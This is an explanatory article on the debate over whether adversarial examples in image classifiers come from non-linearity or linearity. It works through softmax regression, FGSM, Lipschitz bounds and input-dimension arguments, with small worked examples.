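# Are Adversarial Examples Caused by Linearity or Non-Linearity? Neural Networks and Softmax Regression

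## What is an adversarial example, and what must an explanation account for?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. The best-known adversarial examples are altered photographs that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network mislabels, even though it labelled the originals correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in image-recognition networks and named it. More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that labels 94.78% of a set of small test photographs correctly,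 but 0% once an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, saw no consensus on the basic mechanism. The oldest disagreement is over whether neural networks have adversarial examples because they are too non-linear or too linear. To follow it, readers need a few definitions, most of which we can introduce using a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

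### A classifier with four pixels

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from a grayscale image two pixels wide and two pixels high, which belongs to one of three classes: cat, chicken or dog. For each class the classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the class's logit, its raw score. Suppose the four pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and every bias is 0.5. (The logits below are the textbook's; the pixel values, weights and biases are one invented set that produces them.)

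| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −1, 2, −1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2, −1, 2, −1 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum, 13.09. The probabilities keep the same order as the logits, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable.

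If the image is a chicken, the classifier is right. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2.2 - 1.0 = 1.2. An attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

To do that efficiently, an attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast an output rises as each input rises. The gradient of this margin is the chicken weights minus the cat weights, or (3, −3, 3, −3), so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second and fourth. If each pixel moves by 0.15, the logits become 1.9 for cat, 1.3 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, and the classifier classifies the image as a cat with 57% probability.

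That change measures 0.15 in the max norm, which is the largest change to any one input, and 0.3 in the 2-norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. The two measures diverge as the number of inputs grows. Across the 150,528 numbers of a typical large colour image, a change of 0.01 to every number has a 2-norm of almost 4. A claim about adversarial examples therefore means little unless it states a norm and a perturbation size, usually written epsilon (ε). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in its definition and adds that neither the max norm nor the 2-norm is a perfect model of human perception.

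The definition also requires that the change leave the true class the same, which a four-pixel example is too small to show. If someone repaints a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog, and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use an idealised second classifier to stand in for human judgement. In their definition, an adversarial example lies within a set distance of the original, the idealised classifier puts both in the same class, and the trained classifier gets the original right and the altered copy wrong.

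The four-pixel classifier uses softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs. (With two classes, it is equivalent to logistic regression.) The boundaries between classes are always flat. For instance, the boundary between cat and chicken is where the sum of the first and third pixels equals the sum of the second and fourth.

A deep network also computes weighted sums, but in several layers, and it applies an activation function to every intermediate value between layers. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Activation functions let the boundaries bend and the gradient differ from one image to the next. Without them, the layers would be equivalent to a single set of weighted sums.

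Most of the experiments use one of three image collections:

- MNIST: small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, 60,000 training images and ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as aeroplane and cat.
- ImageNet: larger photographs, usually cut to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each, in 1,000 classes.

### Steepness and straightness

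The word "linear" can suggest steepness, which is how large a function's gradient is, or straightness, which is how little the gradient changes from point to point. A function can have either without the other, as functions of a single variable x show. Suppose the original input is x = 0, the margin there is 1, and the classifier is wrong wherever the margin is negative.

| Margin | Steep at x = 0? | Straight? | Nearest wrong answer |
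|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 100x | Yes | Yes | Just past x = 0.01 |
| 1 − 0.1x | No | Yes | Just past x = 10 |
| 1 + 0.01 sin(10x) | No | No | None |
| 1 − 10,000x² | No | No | Just past x = 0.01 on either side |

The first two functions are equally straight, yet one gives a wrong answer a thousand times closer to the original input than the other. The third function is wavy, but its slope never exceeds 0.1 and it never gives a wrong answer. The last function's slope is exactly zero at x = 0, so an attacker who looked only at the gradient there would find no direction to follow, even though a wrong answer is as close as in the first row. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) illustrates how small gradients can give a false sense of robustness, using a family of curves that share one value and one gradient at the starting point. The more sharply one of these curves bends,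 the closer its adversarial example.

The usual measure of nonlinearity is the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes. But multiplying a function by ten makes its second derivative ten times larger without changing how linear it is. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the size of the second derivative by the size of the gradient. They say they do this to distinguish nearly linear models with steep gradients, which are not robust, from those with small gradients, which are.

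For an adversarial example to lie close to the original input, the model's score must be steep somewhere between them. For a margin of 1 to vanish within a distance of 0.01, the average slope along the way must be at least 100, however the function bends. Petersen and Zech turn this into a guarantee for two-class models. If the slope of the score never exceeds L, no adversarial example lies closer to the original input than the absolute value of the score there divided by L. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, but they differ over where the steepness comes from. The function may already be steep at the original input and stay steep, as in the first row, or it may bend and become steep along the way, as in the last.

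Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, put the two possibilities into one inequality. It concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small; for classifiers this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, about 0.37 for the chicken above. For any allowed change δ to an input x,

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ · gradient at x| + γ.

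The first term on the right is the change that the gradient at x predicts, so it grows with steepness. The second, γ, is the largest error in this straight-line prediction anywhere within the allowed distance. It is zero for a straight function and grows as the function bends. If the linearity hypothesis is right, the first term should account for most of the damage in real networks. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large γ is not enough to show that bending causes the errors.

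### The facts to be explained

The changes are tiny. Szegedy and colleagues found a hardly visible one for every image they tried, on three different kinds of network. For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed another ImageNet network's answer with a max-norm change of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Experiments on MNIST often allow much larger changes, up to 0.25, on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them.

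Random changes of the same size do very little. In the four-pixel classifier, there are sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.15, and only one changes the answer. The contrast is far greater in real networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet50, a widely used deep network, and found adversarial examples for 94.2% of ImageNet test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to ten times as long in the 2-norm as the smallest attack they had found. For 97.5% of those images, none of the random changes altered the answer.

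Flat boundaries can also make a classifier resist random noise but fail on a much smaller adversarial change, so this contrast doesn't show that the wrong answers sit in small, intricate pockets. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for flat boundaries, changing the answer by moving in a random direction takes a change longer than the smallest adversarial one by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture, that factor is nearly 400. Their result extends to curved boundaries as long as the curvature is small, so resistance to noise cannot by itself settle whether linearity or non-linearity causes adversarial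 examples.

One gradient step is often enough to find an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for each one with an optimisation procedure that took a fair amount of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves each input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. (In the four-pixel classifier, this gives the attack described above.) With ε at 0.25, FGSM made a maxout network, a type of deep network popular at the time, misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. But Qin and colleagues point out that networks trained only against weak attacks can develop a highly convoluted loss around the training images, so that a few gradient steps find nothing even though adversarial examples still exist. Multi-step attacks, which recompute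 the gradient after each small step, are therefore a more reliable test.

Adversarial examples also transfer: an example made for one model tends to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. When the distortion was enlarged to an average of 0.1, adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second 43% of the time, while random noise of that size caused errors on under 3% of images. At their original distortion of about 0.06, they fooled it only 5.9% of the time, so transfer depends heavily on the size of the change. Even so, a flaw peculiar to one training run would not transfer like this.

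Finally, models without hidden layers have adversarial examples too. Both of these early papers found them in softmax regression, whose logits are linear functions of the input.

### The two explanations

In Szegedy and colleagues' version of the non-linear explanation, deep networks learn functions that change so abruptly that low-probability "pockets" of wrong answers lie close to almost every input. Random changes to the input nearly always miss these pockets, but a search guided by the network's errors finds them.

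The linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues is that models respond nearly in proportion to changes in their inputs, so many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the logits. This requires many input dimensions and a steep enough slope, but the function doesn't have to change abruptly anywhere.

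## Why were adversarial examples first blamed on non-linearity?

People had been fooling classifiers on purpose for years before Szegedy and colleagues did it to deep networks in 2013. The timeline in a talk by Goodfellow (2017) starts with a 2004 paper on spam filters. Deep networks had many non-linear layers, which made them powerful, so it was natural to suspect that these layers also caused adversarial examples.

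### The assumption that failed

The paper starts from the argument that depth helps because a stack of non-linear layers lets a network give sensible answers far from its training images. Such a network can, for instance, recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though almost every pixel differs from the training images.

The argument assumes that inputs very close to a training image are easy to classify. For a training image x, there should be some small radius ε such that the network gives the correct class a high probability for every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. Many kernel methods, which classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples, rely on this smoothness assumption. Szegedy and colleagues' main result was that the assumption fails for deep networks.

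### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

To show this, they posed an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. This problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because a label either changes or doesn't, which gives a search no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for label l, which changes gradually, and minimised

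c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

again keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of distortion. If c is very high, the best choice is to leave the image almost unchanged, and the label stays the same. If c is low, r can grow until the network answers l. Trying different values of c leads to a small change that is just big enough.

They solved each of these problems with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The box is the allowed range of pixel values. If the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, this method would find the closest adversarial example exactly. Neural network losses are not convex, so the search can miss closer examples, and the distortions in the paper are upper limits on the true distances.

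The search made AlexNet label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, or a typical pixel change of about 1.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Random noise had a much weaker effect than adversarial distortion. MNIST digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 were hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. None of the adversarial digits did, even though they had only about one-sixteenth as much distortion.

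### Pockets like the rational numbers

These results looked contradictory because a network that does well on new test images should not fail on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the "pockets" of wrong answers are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so widespread that one lies near nearly every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions.

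The rational numbers have both properties. They are dense, meaning there is one as close as you like to any number on the line, and they take up no length. All the rationals can be listed in a sequence. If we cover the first with an interval of length 0.0005, the second with one of length 0.00025, and so on, halving each time, the intervals cover every rational number but have a total length of only 0.001. We can make this total as small as we like, so a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational.

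In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into a classifier. It is meant to label positive numbers "+" and negative numbers "−", but it labels only the irrational numbers correctly and mislabels the rational ones.

| Input | Kind of number | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2 = 1.41421356… | Positive, irrational | + | Yes |
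| 1.4142 | Positive, rational | − | No |
| −√2 | Negative, irrational | − | Yes |
| −1.4142 | Negative, rational | + | No |

This classifier is right with probability 1 on numbers drawn at random. Random noise doesn't expose the problem, because adding it to √2 gives another irrational number with probability 1. But an attacker can fool the classifier by cutting off the decimals. Stopping at 1.4142 changes the input by less than 0.00002, and keeping more digits makes the change as small as the attacker likes. In principle, then, a classifier can be highly accurate and resistant to noise and still have an adversarial example next to every input.

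### What "discontinuous" can mean

An ordinary neural network's wrong answers can't be dense among its right answers. Weighted sums, ReLUs and the softmax function are all continuous, and so is any chain of them, although the abstract of the 2013 paper describes networks as "fairly discontinuous". If the margin at an image is positive, it therefore stays positive for all images that are close enough, so every confidently correct answer has a small ball of correct answers around it. For the same reason, every adversarial example with a negative margin has a small ball of wrong answers around it. At most, the wrong answers can lie within an imperceptible distance of nearly every image.

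A continuous function can be called "discontinuous" only loosely, to mean that it is very steep. For example, suppose a classifier with one input x gives a class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)). As x rises from −0.005 to 0.005, the probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, which looks like a break on a graph running from −1 to 1. Yet this classifier is logistic regression, and its logit, 1000x, is a straight line, so a linear model with large weights can produce an abrupt change in output.

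### The layer-by-layer bound

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to measure how unstable a network can be. They used the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

for every input x and change r, where φ(x) is the network's output. For a smooth function with a single output, L is the length of the largest gradient anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

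Calculating L exactly for a deep network is very hard, but it's easy to find a number that L can't exceed. Consider one layer, which turns x into max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of biases:

1. Before the ReLU, changing x to x + r changes the layer's values by Wr. The biases cancel out.
2. The ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the change in the layer's output is no longer than Wr.
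3. The length of Wr is at most ‖W‖ times the length of r. Here ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix, the largest factor by which it stretches any input.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring values, doesn't widen gaps either. Each layer feeds the next, so the factors multiply, and L is at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖ for a network of K layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind for a neural network.

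The paper gives a bound for each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

| Layer | Bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
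| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No layer stretches its input by more than a factor of 11, but together the layers allow a factor of roughly 790,000. That is large enough for a tiny change to the image to cause a huge change in the logits.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't show that they exist. The product of the layers' norms equals the most that the network can stretch a change to its input only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged.

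In practice the gap can be more than a thousandfold. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs, few enough to search the whole input space for the steepest point. The product of the norms was 19,248, while the steepest slope they found was 17.1. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a bound of 2,510 for the convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet, but the steepest slope at any of 500 ImageNet pictures was 1.44.

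### Steepness again, not curvature

A deeper problem with using this bound as evidence for the non-linear explanation is that it measures how steep the network could be, not how much it bends. Every factor in the bound is the norm of a linear map, and as *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) points out, the bound depends only on the weight matrices. If we deleted every ReLU from a network built only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the network would become completely linear, but the bound would stay the same.

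The ReLUs can even make a network less steep. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs the first minus the second. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the bound on the slope is 2. The output equals x, so its slope is 1, half the bound. Without the ReLUs, the output would be x − (−x) = 2x, and its slope would equal the bound.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* tests this on real networks. For random pairs of ImageNet pictures, it divides the distance between the network's outputs by the distance between the pictures. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio from 0.0073 to 0.091 for AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. Two random pictures are far apart, so these ratios don't measure how steep a network is close to one picture. Still, they don't support the idea that the non-linear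 parts amplify changes.

### A picture without a mechanism

The analogy with rational numbers doesn't explain how the pockets would get there. Tanay and Griffin asked why a deep network would ever learn a rule as strange as the one in their classifier. Training rewards a network for correct answers on the training images. It might leave errors elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why there would be one beside almost every image. Being non-linear enough to represent pockets only makes it possible for a network to have them.

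Later work also cast doubt on whether the wrong answers form small pockets at all. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the wrong answers filled a long, unbroken stretch of the path. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gu and Rigazio found that the pockets were relatively large and continuous. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, concluded that many adversarial images "inhabit relatively dense regions". (They meant solid regions full of adversarial images, almost the opposite of a scattering like the rational numbers.)

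The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for dozens of directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions. In a normally trained network, the distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and the changes became visible only after about the fiftieth. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them. Isolated pockets should have produced such gaps nearly everywhere, and Paiton and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the 2013 picture.

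One part of that picture has survived better. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% sure that it belonged to a chosen class. After doing this many times, they found that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. They infer that every image lies very close to the region that the network assigns to any given class. Szegedy and colleagues likewise thought that there were wrong answers near every image, but they expected them to be extremely rare. On Salvatore and colleagues' account, they fill much of the space of possible images. (A set can vary in every direction and still have little volume, so the count of directions alone doesn't establish this.)

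### Overfitting, averaging and generative training

Later writers often make the 2013 paper sound more definite than it is. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, credits Szegedy and colleagues with a "High Non-Linearity Hypothesis". Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), has them blaming poor regularisation as well. (Regularisation means any technique that discourages a network from fitting quirks of its training data, which is known as overfitting.)

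The paper does say that the expressiveness of deep networks leads them to learn solutions with counter-intuitive properties. But it presents the pockets only as a "possible explanation", and the authors admit that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur. They thought adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting", because many also fooled networks with different settings or different training images. Their experiments also included softmax regression, which has no hidden layers that could cause adversarial examples.

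The confusion about regularisation is understandable, since the paper recommends both penalising the norm of each layer during training and training on adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples brought a small MNIST network's test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues described "speculative explanations" in which adversarial examples were due to extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with too little regularisation and model averaging. They didn't say who had proposed these explanations. Szegedy and Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Goodfellow and colleagues then tested two related ideas on MNIST, using FGSM with ε = 0.25.

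The first idea was that each network makes its own odd mistakes, so averaging many networks should cancel them out. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks, each trained with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. An attack on the whole group caused an error rate of 91.1%, no better than the 89.4% for a single network. An attack designed against just one of the twelve still caused the group an error rate of 87.9%.

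This is strong evidence that the networks shared their weaknesses at that perturbation size. But a change of 0.25 to every pixel is about four times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed on MNIST. At the smaller size, adversarial examples made for one network seldom fooled another trained on a different half of the data, so averaging might help more at that size.

The second idea was that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to tell the classes apart, not what a real digit looks like. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, so it might be confident only about realistic images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the MP-DBM, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top and that an attacker can target using gradients. It got only 0.88% of normal test digits wrong, but 97.5% of adversarial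 ones. This showed that being generative is not enough, though they accepted that some other kind of generative training might still help.

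## How can tiny changes add up in a linear function, and does dimension matter?

The 2013 paper described pockets of wrong answers but did not explain what causes them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mechanism that needs only a weighted sum, so it applies to softmax regression as well as to deep networks. They reasoned that because an 8-bit image stores each pixel in steps of 1/255 of the full range and discards anything finer, a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than one step. But in a weighted sum with enough inputs, changes this small can add up to enough to change the answer.

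### The best attack on a weighted sum

A linear classifier with two classes can use a single score, w · x + b, where w · x is the sum of the n inputs in x, each multiplied by its weight in w, and b is the bias. The classifier picks the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. Suppose an image belongs to the first class and has a positive score. The attacker adds a change η to the image, with each entry of η between −ε and ε.

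1. The new score is w · (x + η) + b, which equals the old score plus w · η. The shift therefore depends on the weights and the change, but not on the image.
2. The shift is a sum of n terms, w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Because the max norm limits each entry separately, the attacker can make every term as low as possible without affecting the others.
3. The lowest possible value of term i is −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets it by moving input i by ε against the sign of its weight. The best change is therefore η = −ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. (To raise the score instead, the attacker uses +ε sign(w).)
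4. Together, these changes lower the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the 1-norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁.

The answer flips when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the margin, so the attacker needs an ε above the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. In the four-pixel classifier, the margin was 1.2 and the weights, (3, −3, 3, −3), had a 1-norm of 12, so any ε above 0.1 would have been enough.

If an image has n pixels and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the 1-norm of the weights is mn and the score shifts by εmn. The shift can therefore grow in proportion to n, even though the limit on each pixel stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography means hiding a message inside something else). A linear model responds to whichever signal lines up best with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

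### Why random noise doesn't add up

Suppose a classifier has 784 inputs, as for an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.25, each pixel can shift the score by 0.025. If all 784 shifts are in the same direction, they change the score by 19.6.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, about half the pixels push the score one way and half the other, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.025 × √784, or 0.7. The deliberate change shifts the score 28 times as much as a typical random one, and 28 is the square root of 784, the number of pixels.

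| Pixels moved in the harmful direction | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| 392 (half, the average for coin tosses) | 0 |
| 406 (one standard deviation above the average) | 0.7 |
| 492 (63%) | 5 |
| 784 (all) | 19.6 |

If the margin is 5, random signs will flip the answer less than once in 100 billion tries. An attacker who knows the weights can do it by moving every pixel by just over 0.064. Even at 0.25, the attacker doesn't need to get every pixel right, since 63% is almost enough. (These figures ignore the limits of the pixel range. A black pixel can't get any darker, so an attacker who must keep MNIST pixels between 0 and 1 will achieve less than the full 19.6.)

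The same cancellation makes training with random noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

### Limiting the length of the change

Suppose the attacker must instead keep the 2-norm of the change η to at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · η is at most ‖w‖‖η‖, with equality only if η points in the same direction as w. The most harmful change is therefore −εw/‖w‖, which points in the opposite direction and lowers the score by ε‖w‖. The nearest misclassified input lies just beyond a distance of the margin divided by ‖w‖.

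This attack changes the pixels with large weights most, whereas the max-norm attack changes every pixel by the same amount. When all the weights have the same size, the two attacks make the same change. In the example above, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a change with a 2-norm of 7. The weights have a 2-norm of 2.8, so the shift is again 7 × 2.8 = 19.6.

A random change of the same length typically shifts the score by only ε‖w‖/√n, so the factor of √n appears again. Fawzi and colleagues also proved a result for attacks between the random and worst cases. If an attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions, but can combine them in the best possible way, then fooling a linear classifier with n inputs takes a change about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest adversarial one. If m is 1% of n, that factor is only 10.

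### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that an attacker could follow. But for a small enough change, the loss J is close to a straight line:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The last term is a weighted sum of the entries of η, with the gradient in place of the weights. The argument for the best max-norm change then carries over, this time with the aim of raising the loss, and gives FGSM:

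η = ε sign(∇J(x)).

If the linear approximation is accurate, the loss rises by ε‖∇J(x)‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack that requires so little computation should work on deep networks if they behave almost linearly, and they took its success as evidence for their hypothesis.

In logistic regression, FGSM is exact even though the loss is nonlinear. The loss depends only on the score of the correct class and always falls as that score rises, so the change that lowers the score most also raises the loss most.

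With three or more classes, the gradient mixes several attacks. For each wrong class, take its weights minus those of the correct class, then multiply by the probability that the classifier gives to that wrong class. The gradient is the sum of the results. In the four-pixel example, it is

0.21 × (−3, 3, −3, 3) + 0.10 × (−1, 2, −3, 0) = (−0.73, 0.83, −0.93, 0.63),

where the first bracket is for cat and the second for dog. The signs match the best attack towards "cat". When several wrong classes pull in different directions, however, the signs of the mixture may not match the best attack towards any of them. FGSM can then miss an adversarial example even though the logits are perfectly linear.

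### Does the score grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin accepted the algebra but not the conclusion about dimension. The shift w · η grows with the number of inputs, but so does w · x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. Their ratio stays the same, so a larger image is no easier to attack. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) agreed with them in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*.

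Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 by interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending their neighbours, and added a little random noise to both versions. Then they trained a linear support vector machine on each version. This classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave a wide gap between them. For both sizes, they measured how long a change had to be to make the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits.

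| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 40,000 |
| Error rate without an attack | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2-norm of the change | 4.6 | 31 |
| Typical change per pixel | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The longer change is spread over 51 times as many pixels, so it doesn't mean that the second classifier is more robust. The typical change per pixel (the 2-norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels) is almost identical for the two classifiers, and the altered digits look equally distorted, so dimension made no difference for this problem.

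Copying pixels gives an exact version of this result. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) replaced every MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that every possible classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε if and only if every possible classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε, which are the same size per pixel.

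To see why, suppose you have a robust classifier for the small digits. You can use it on the large digits by first averaging each block back to a single pixel. Averaging makes any change at least b times shorter, so an attacker needs a change at least b times as long. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than dimension. But their proof is about the best classifier that could exist, and training may not find it.

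### Two ways for weights to shrink

If you multiply all the weights and the bias by ten, the classifier's predictions stay the same. The margin and the attacker's shift both become ten times larger. A growing shift is therefore dangerous only if the margin doesn't grow in proportion.

Suppose the margin stays at 1 as the number of inputs grows, and the attacker can change each input by 0.01. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how fast the weights shrink.

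| Number of inputs, n | Shift if each weight has size 1/n | Shift if each weight has size 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 150,528 | 0.01 | 3.9 |

The score in the middle column is essentially an average, so adding more inputs doesn't help the attacker. In the last column, the shift grows as √n and is large enough to flip the answer by 40,000 inputs.

The margin can stay at 1 in both columns, but for different reasons. With weights of size 1/n, most pixels have to move the score towards the right answer. This happens with enlarged digits, because all copies of a pixel move the score in the same direction. With weights of size 1/√n, the pixels' contributions have to mostly cancel, as they do when the weights are random.

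Higher dimension can still do harm when the pixels agree. Suppose every pixel leans towards the correct class by a small amount s, with independent random noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the classifier weights all pixels equally. To flip the classification of a typical image, an attacker has to cancel the lean in each pixel, which takes an ε of about s, whatever the number of pixels. But with more pixels, s can be smaller without hurting accuracy, so a smaller ε is enough to flip the classification.

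| Number of pixels | Lean per pixel needed for 99.7% accuracy | Change per pixel that flips a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| 784 | 0.05 | About 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.007 | About 0.007 |

A classifier with only four pixels to go on can be accurate only if each pixel is strong evidence, so an attacker has to make an obvious change to fool it. If there are 40,000 pixels, it can be just as accurate when the evidence in each one is so weak that an attacker could remove it from all of them without anyone noticing. High dimension therefore allows a linear classifier to be both accurate and fragile, but doesn't force it to be. Enlarging an image of a digit doesn't have this effect, because copies of a pixel are not independent evidence.

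### Networks at their random start

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that Goodfellow's argument did not account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs, d, grows. Engineers usually start training from random weights with variance inversely proportional to d, so that signals don't grow too large or fade from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, so the attacker's shift grows as √d instead of d, as in the last column of the first table above.

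Changing the norm doesn't avoid the problem. Keeping the typical change per pixel the same requires the limit on the 2-norm to grow as √d, as in the experiment with enlarged digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that with this adjustment, the damage under any of the standard norms is proportional to d times the typical size of a gradient entry. To be equally robust at every image size, a network would need gradient entries that shrink at least as fast as 1/d.

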